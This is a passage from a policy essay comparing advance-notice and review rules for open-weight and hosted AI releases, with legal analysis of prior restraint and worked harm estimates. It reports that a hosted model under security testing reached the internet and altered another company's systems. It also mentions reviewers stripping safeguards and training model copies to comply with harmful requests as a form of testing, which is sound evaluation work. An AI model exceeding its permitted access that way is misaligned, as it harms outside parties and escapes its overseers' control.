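As Özcan and colleagues pointed out, it was unclear in 2025 whether the Chinese government would limit open releases to protect strategic interests. The commerce ministry's reported talks with AI companies in 2026 suggest that officials have at least considered doing so.

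If the talks led to a licensing rule, developers might need permission to post weights on a site such as Hugging Face. Chinese officials would then learn of these models before release, while other governments would still learn of them from announcements and download pages. The rule would aim to keep valuable technology in China. It might stop a harmless model from spreading as easily as a dangerous one, and the developer could still offer either to foreigners through an API.

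### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

No British law requires a developer to tell the government about a new general-purpose model, however the model is released. The UK AI Security Institute tests models when their developers let it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can test published weights without permission, as it did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In a response to a consultation on AI cyber security, the UK Government said it would put binding requirements on the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful systems. It planned to build on voluntary commitments from the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Özcan and colleagues expected a bill in 2025, but none had appeared by autumn 2026.

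The Seoul commitments apply to both open-weight releases and API deployments. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep severe risks below limits they set themselves. They included Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, all of which have published weights. The commitments don't specify how long before a release a company should contact a government.

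Voluntary testing works best for companies that want a relationship with the institute, and those have mostly been developers of closed models. An open-weight developer abroad can publish without being tested. The institute's findings may persuade a willing company to strengthen or delay a model, but the institute has no legal power to block a release or order a withdrawal.

### The rules compared

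Whether a developer publishes weights or hosts its model affects notice in only two of the systems below, and in both, a developer that only publishes weights has less to do. The American federal framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, and the Chinese measures may not apply to a company that publishes weights without offering a service in China.

| Rule | Who is told, and when | Does publishing weights change the notice duty? | Power over a model after release |
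|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | The Commission, within two weeks of the developer meeting or foreseeing the compute threshold | No | The Commission can request withdrawal or recall, but copies remain |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The AI Office, by launch, with up to 15 business days' delay for the full report | No, but safeguards must suit the release mode | The company promises to withdraw or recall the model if necessary |
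| California SB 53 | The public, before or at deployment | No | Fines for breaking the reporting rules |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public, through safety frameworks, and the state within 72 hours of an incident | No | Fines for breaking the reporting rules |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The attorney general, up to 30 days after release | No | Shutdown only of copies the developer controls |
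| China's Interim Measures | The authorities, in practice before a large public service opens | Probably, if the developer offers no service in China | Action against services in China |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | No duty in either case | No specific power |
| US federal framework (voluntary) | The government, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes, it reportedly excludes open-weight models | None under the framework, though other laws may apply |

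## Whether notice rules should differ by release mode

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether notice rules should treat open-weight and hosted models differently. Some want stricter conditions for open weights, and others want one rule based on what a model can do. Much of the industry wants governments not to regulate open weights. A fourth group would let developers publish weights only after a period of hosted access.

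### Stricter notice for open weights

Hardly anyone has explicitly proposed a longer notice period for open weights. Özcan and colleagues come closest, since they want stricter conditions for publishing weights as models become more capable. They also warn in *Beyond the Binary* that the EU could end up with a two-tier system in which officials examine closed models rigorously but give equally capable open-weight models little attention.

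The best argument for requiring longer notice for open-weight releases is that reviewers have more to test and only one chance to act on the results. Thirty days may therefore be enough for a hosted model but too short for the weights of the same model.

Longer notice helps only if testers are available to use the extra time, and the American testing centre has a small budget. Longer notice also achieves little when a similar model is already public. Requiring it for every open-weight model would mostly delay harmless releases, which is a good reason to tie stricter conditions to capability.

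### One rule for every capable model

In July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated such a ban. He wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

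Amodei accepts that open weights may be riskier, because developers can't easily monitor their use and can't withdraw them. He would use tests to determine whether that is true of a particular model. The same rule could then produce different results for the two release modes. If testers examine each model in the form outsiders will get, they will test open weights without safeguards, and some models that pass as hosted services will fail as downloads.

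Amodei's proposal goes well beyond notice, as the title of Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) indicates. In an essay published that June, he compared AI models to aeroplanes and called for mandatory outside audits of models above a compute threshold. Coin Insider quotes him as writing that a release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model falls short. Nobody can reverse the publication of weights, so for open-weight models the government would have to act before release.

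MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses Meta's Muse Spark to argue that open-weight and hosted models should go through the same review. During a security test of version 1.1, a hosted model, a contractor's setup error let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt it from review under the August framework, even though publishing a model's weights does not make it behave better.

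MacCarthy also answers the objection that testing open weights is pointless because users can strip the safeguards. He points out that closed models can lose their safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This comparison understates the difference between open and closed models, since a host can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account. A better answer is that reviewers can strip the safeguards themselves and test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

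### Light treatment for open weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter that Nvidia backed before the August framework, is the main statement of the opposite view. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Meta, Google and Mistral. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI signed later and Anthropic did not sign.

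The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that a wide range of researchers will find faults in open models that outsiders can't see in closed ones. They oppose prohibiting open weights but take no position on notice, so a company could sign the letter and still support a requirement to notify the government 30 days before a release.

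Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The signatories' argument is stronger in cybersecurity, where Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an attack. Even there, a hospital that installs updates slowly may be worse off when everyone gets the same model on the same day.

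Truth on the Market makes a different argument against restricting open weights. When the White House accused Moonshot of copying an American model, its complaints were about fraudulent API access and smuggled chips, neither of which depends on publishing weights. This is a fair objection to punishing open release for other offences, but it has little bearing on advance notice, which deals with what people can do with the weights after release.

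Some opponents of restrictions also question the distinction between open and closed models. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for the NTIA study, calls such distinctions "somewhat arbitrary". But if they are arbitrary, exempting open models is as hard to justify as placing a special burden on them.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. If the schedule were public, officials would know about the releases well in advance without a separate notice rule.

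### Hosted access before weights

In the sequence Thinking Machines proposes, defenders with early access first look for weaknesses and fix them. Vetted defenders then fine-tune the model to build tools that detect attacks, and vetted safety researchers study its internal workings. Monitored public use comes next and shows how people try to misuse the model while the company can still stop them.

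Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It gave four outside organisations early access to its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It also trained copies of the models to comply with harmful requests. The models were an easy case because they weren't among the most capable, and the altered copies gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did.

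Özcan and colleagues propose tiers based on both how capable the model is and who receives its weights. For models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, developers would let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might never be safe to publish.

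When a developer offers hosted access first, the launch warns a government with weak notice rules while the developer can still decide not to release the weights. However, hosting a large model costs money, and a small laboratory might need a cloud company to do it.

### Developers abroad

An American rule would bind Meta and Nvidia but probably not Moonshot or DeepSeek. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too.

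MacCarthy suggests making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the United States. That could influence Moonshot, which earns money from its API and from agreements with large hosts. The condition would have no effect on a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing to Americans.

MacCarthy also compares a ban on dangerous weights to laws against guns, child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement, which governments enforce imperfectly but usefully. Guns are a poor comparison because nobody can copy one for free. Copyright is a closer comparison but not a very encouraging one. Enforcement keeps pirated films off reputable sites, but determined people can usually still find them.

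Even if foreign developers never notify anyone, notice from domestic ones can still be useful. In the worked example, notice about an American open-weight model keeps a third of its value if a comparable foreign model appears after four months, and none if one is already available. The objection is therefore most serious for abilities in which foreign open-weight models lead, as Kimi K3 briefly did in some kinds of coding in July 2026.

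### Small developers

A 30-day wait hurts a startup with six months of money left far more than it hurts Google. Amodei's exemption for less capable models would spare most small developers, but not all. A company with ten employees can fine-tune a very capable open-weight model and publish the result, and a rule that covers altered copies would apply to that company.

A fixed threshold would also cover more small developers every year, because abilities that only the largest companies can produce in 2026 may be common by 2028. One solution is to exempt any model that adds nothing to the dangerous abilities of models people can already download. The exemption would grow as open-weight models improve. But a series of small steps can still reach a dangerous level, a weakness that Wallace and colleagues identified in OpenAI's use of marginal risk.

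Officials could reduce the burden by reviewing a model while its developer prepares the launch and by running the tests at public expense. Thinking Machines arranged for four organisations to test Inkling, but a university department might not be able to do the same.

### Who gains from a rule

Open-weight developers suspect that strict rules would mainly benefit their closed competitors. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that a company's business model helps predict its position. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to proprietary models and were preparing to go public, while Nvidia gains from every additional model that people run. OpenAI is an exception, since it signed the letter supporting open-weight AI.

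Amodei replies that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* calls his position defensible in principle. A proposal can benefit the company making it and still be right, so its likely effects matter more than Anthropic's motives. A rule that delayed only open-weight releases would give closed models an extra month without a free competitor, while a uniform rule would delay both kinds of release.

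An exemption can also favour closed companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some open-weight developers worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". They don't know whether they could submit their own models to the August framework. Officials could solve this problem by letting any developer volunteer.

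An exemption for open weights could also encourage developers to choose the release mode that nobody can reverse. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that lawyers and policy analysts described the exemption for published weights in the 2025 export rule as a loophole. Most companies that host their models would probably keep doing so, since few would give away their main product to save a month. A company like Meta, which has released models both ways, could switch more easily.

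Even a few developers switching from hosting their models to publishing the weights would matter. In the worked example, a hosted model leaves 0.0375 months of expected harm with a review and 0.075 without one, while weights published without a review leave 0.60. Suppose a government reviews hosted models but exempts open weights, and one of 15 hosts publishes its weights to avoid the review. Compared with hosting without a review, that switch adds 0.525 months of expected harm, which equals the total the review saves for the other 14 hosts.

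This is a small risk while the American review is voluntary, because a host that dislikes it can decline. The risk would grow if Congress made the review mandatory and kept the exemption. A stricter rule for open weights would push developers towards hosting instead. That would reduce the risk, but users would lose the privacy and independence of running a model themselves.

### When notice becomes permission

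Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The commentator Zvi calls it an "ad hoc licensing regime" in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Even MacCarthy, who wants the review to cover more models, calls it voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten export controls against a company that refuses. White House adviser David Sacks has made a similar complaint about mandatory testing, comparing Amodei's proposal to the state offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

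A notice duty doesn't always grow into a licensing requirement. American regulators loosened their encryption rules, replacing a licence with an email notice in 2000 and narrowing the duty to send it in 2021. AI developers have more reason to worry, because officials who dislike a planned release can use other powers against the company.

Congress could limit those powers by listing the grounds on which officials may object, requiring written reasons, and letting the release go ahead if officials miss the deadline. These limits would protect developers but make notice less effective, because officials who can't act have to rely on the developer's cooperation.

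### Prior restraint and the Bernstein case

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to require permission, rather than just notice, before a release. It forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If publishing weights is speech, requiring permission first could be a prior restraint.

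Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish between two kinds of prior restraint. They expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a "classic" prior restraint, which is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An "administrative" prior restraint is a licensing procedure with legal safeguards, and courts accept it more readily. Mark and Scher put approval rules for model releases in this second category, whether the developer publishes weights or opens an API.

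The Supreme Court described the necessary safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Censors had to decide within a short, fixed time. To keep a film off the screen, they had to go to court and prove their case, and the court had to rule promptly.

The best-known case about publishing software began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper describing how it worked. Export rules required him to get permission from the State Department, which refused it for both the program and the paper. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts the legal dispute that followed.

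Bernstein won in the district court, which held that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech. The court also suggested that object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, is protected. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein two to one, but only because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government settled first.

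The opinion is therefore not binding, although other courts often cite it. Lawyers disagree about what it meant for object code. Mark and Scher write that the panel found object code unprotected, while Rozenshtein reads the opinion as leaving the question open. This matters because weights resemble object code more than source code.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech because people don't use them to express ideas to each other. Their main use is to make a computer do something, and even an expert can't read a list of billions of numbers. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to show someone how a padlock works is to hand it over. Treating the padlock as speech for that reason would make everything speech.

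*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that a language model's weights are protected expression because they encode a large collection of human writing, which the developers selected and weighted. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would present the world differently from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court has treated the selection of other people's speech as expression, even when a company uses algorithms to do it. The paper also compares weights to the etchings on a CD, which nobody can read even though the music on the CD is protected.

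Paradis argues persuasively that unreadability can't be the whole test. His CD example is weaker, because a CD reproduces a particular recording, while a model can produce countless texts that contradict one another. He acknowledges this difference but sees no basis in existing law for treating it as decisive. Even Rozenshtein allows exceptions, such as for someone who distributes weights to protest AI regulation. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, he and two colleagues also deny that weights lie wholly outside the First Amendment.

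In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that what AI systems write is speech. A court could agree and still uphold limits on releasing model weights, since a law can restrict their distribution without dictating what the model writes.

If weights are speech, a court still has to decide how strictly to examine the law. Paradis expects strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts use a less strict test when a law regulates conduct that also expresses something. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* traces this test to the case of David O'Brien, whom the government prosecuted in 1966 for burning his draft card in protest. Under it, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than is essential to that interest. O'Brien lost, as did the defendants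 in a 2001 case about code for unlocking DVDs, although the court in that case accepted that the code was speech.

These tests suggest how to write a legally safer rule. Paradis objects particularly to laws that target a model's size, so a rule based on measured hacking ability should be easier to defend than one based on training compute. Rozenshtein points out that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. A rule that allows hosted access during a review would therefore interfere less with what people can say and read. But a rule that covers only the publication of weights might look more like an attack on expression than one that treats every release alike.

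### A duty to notify and a duty to ask

A duty only to notify should be easier to defend than a duty to obtain permission, because the developer stays free to publish. In March 2026, a federal court in California considered xAI's argument that a state law unconstitutionally compels speech by making AI developers post a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that the court found the law probably regulates commercial speech, which has less protection, and is probably constitutional.

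The ruling only partly supports the case for notice. The court reasoned that the summaries help customers choose between models, but customers would not see a confidential notice to the government. A university that gives weights away may also not be engaged in commerce. The government would probably have to rely on national security instead, and no court has decided such a case about weights.

If a developer must notify the government and then wait 30 days before release, it can't publish during that time, whatever the law calls the requirement. A fixed wait that ends automatically is still much less of a burden than a permit that officials can withhold indefinitely. Notice with no wait is probably the easiest to defend, followed by notice with a short fixed wait, and then a permit requirement.

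Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This is sensible because the protections in *Freedman* place little burden on the government if weights turn out not to be speech, and they may keep courts from striking down the law if weights are. However, these protections require officials to have evidence ready by a deadline, which is hard for a testing centre with few staff.

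Mark and Scher add that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval. Courts expect clear authority from Congress when an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for a technology that changes within months.

### Two rules compared

The two hypothetical rules below make it easier to compare a uniform rule with one that differs by release mode. Both combine notice with a review period.

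| | Uniform rule | Rule that differs by mode |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First release of any model above a set level of cyber or biological ability | The same level of ability, but opening hosted access and publishing weights count as separate releases |
| Length | 30 days | 14 days before hosted access, 60 days before publication |
| Access for testers | The model without safeguards, and fine-tuning | The model without safeguards before hosted access; the weights or unrestricted fine-tuning before publication |
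| When time runs out | The developer may release the model in either mode | The developer may go ahead, unless the government has asked a court to stop publication |
| Hosted access during the wait | Only for vetted defenders | For everyone after day 14, with monitoring |

For a model that stays hosted, the uniform 30-day rule prevents slightly more harm than the 14-day rule. If reviewers catch half of the faults in 30 days and a quarter in 14, the uniform rule leaves 0.0375 months of harm and the 14-day rule leaves 0.056. But the uniform rule also delays every hosted launch by 16 more days. The delay would be worthwhile if most of the harm came in the first weeks or if withdrawals were usually as disruptive as Fable 5's.

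For open weights, the comparison depends on what hosted use reveals. Under the rule that differs by mode, a developer can host the model from day 14 to day 60, which is about the month and a half that a host needs to find a fault in the worked example. Suppose half of all faults appear in ordinary use during that time, and the other half appear only after someone alters the weights. Reviewers catch half of the second group under either rule. The remaining harm is:

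- Uniform rule: 0.05 × 0.5 × 12 = 0.30
- Rule that differs by mode: (0.025 × 1.5) + (0.025 × 0.5 × 12) = 0.19

If hosted use revealed no faults, both rules would leave 0.30, and the longer wait would help only if reviewers used it to find more faults. Hosted use could well fail to reveal dangers such as help with biological weapons, because criminals may wait for a copy that nobody monitors.

Hosted access during the longer wait would offset part of users' loss. If it provides half the benefit of downloadable weights, users would lose the equivalent of 37 days of benefits over the 60 days, compared with 30 under the uniform rule. If a developer can't afford to host its model, users would lose the full 60 days. Exempting weights that add no dangerous abilities beyond those already available would help many such developers.

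The two rules also differ at the deadline. Under the uniform rule, a developer may publish on day 31 even if testers are halfway through an alarming experiment. The other rule lets the government take its evidence to a judge, as *Freedman* requires, while the hosted service continues. The judge would have to rule quickly on technical and perhaps classified evidence, and could wrongly block or wrongly allow the release.

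A uniform rule is simpler and gives developers no reason to prefer one release mode over the other. A rule that requires longer notice for open weights could tempt a developer to give notice of a hosted release, launch the model after the shorter 14-day notice period, and publish the weights the next day. The government could fine the company but couldn't recall the copies. Penalties would have to be large enough to deter this, and they would work only on companies within the law's jurisdiction.

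The two rules differ most when a developer changes its plans. Suppose a company opens an API in March and decides in July to publish the weights in September. Under the uniform rule, the review in March covers both releases, so the company owes no further notice. Under the rule that varies by release mode, the company notifies the government in July, and testers have 60 days with the weights while customers keep using the hosted service.
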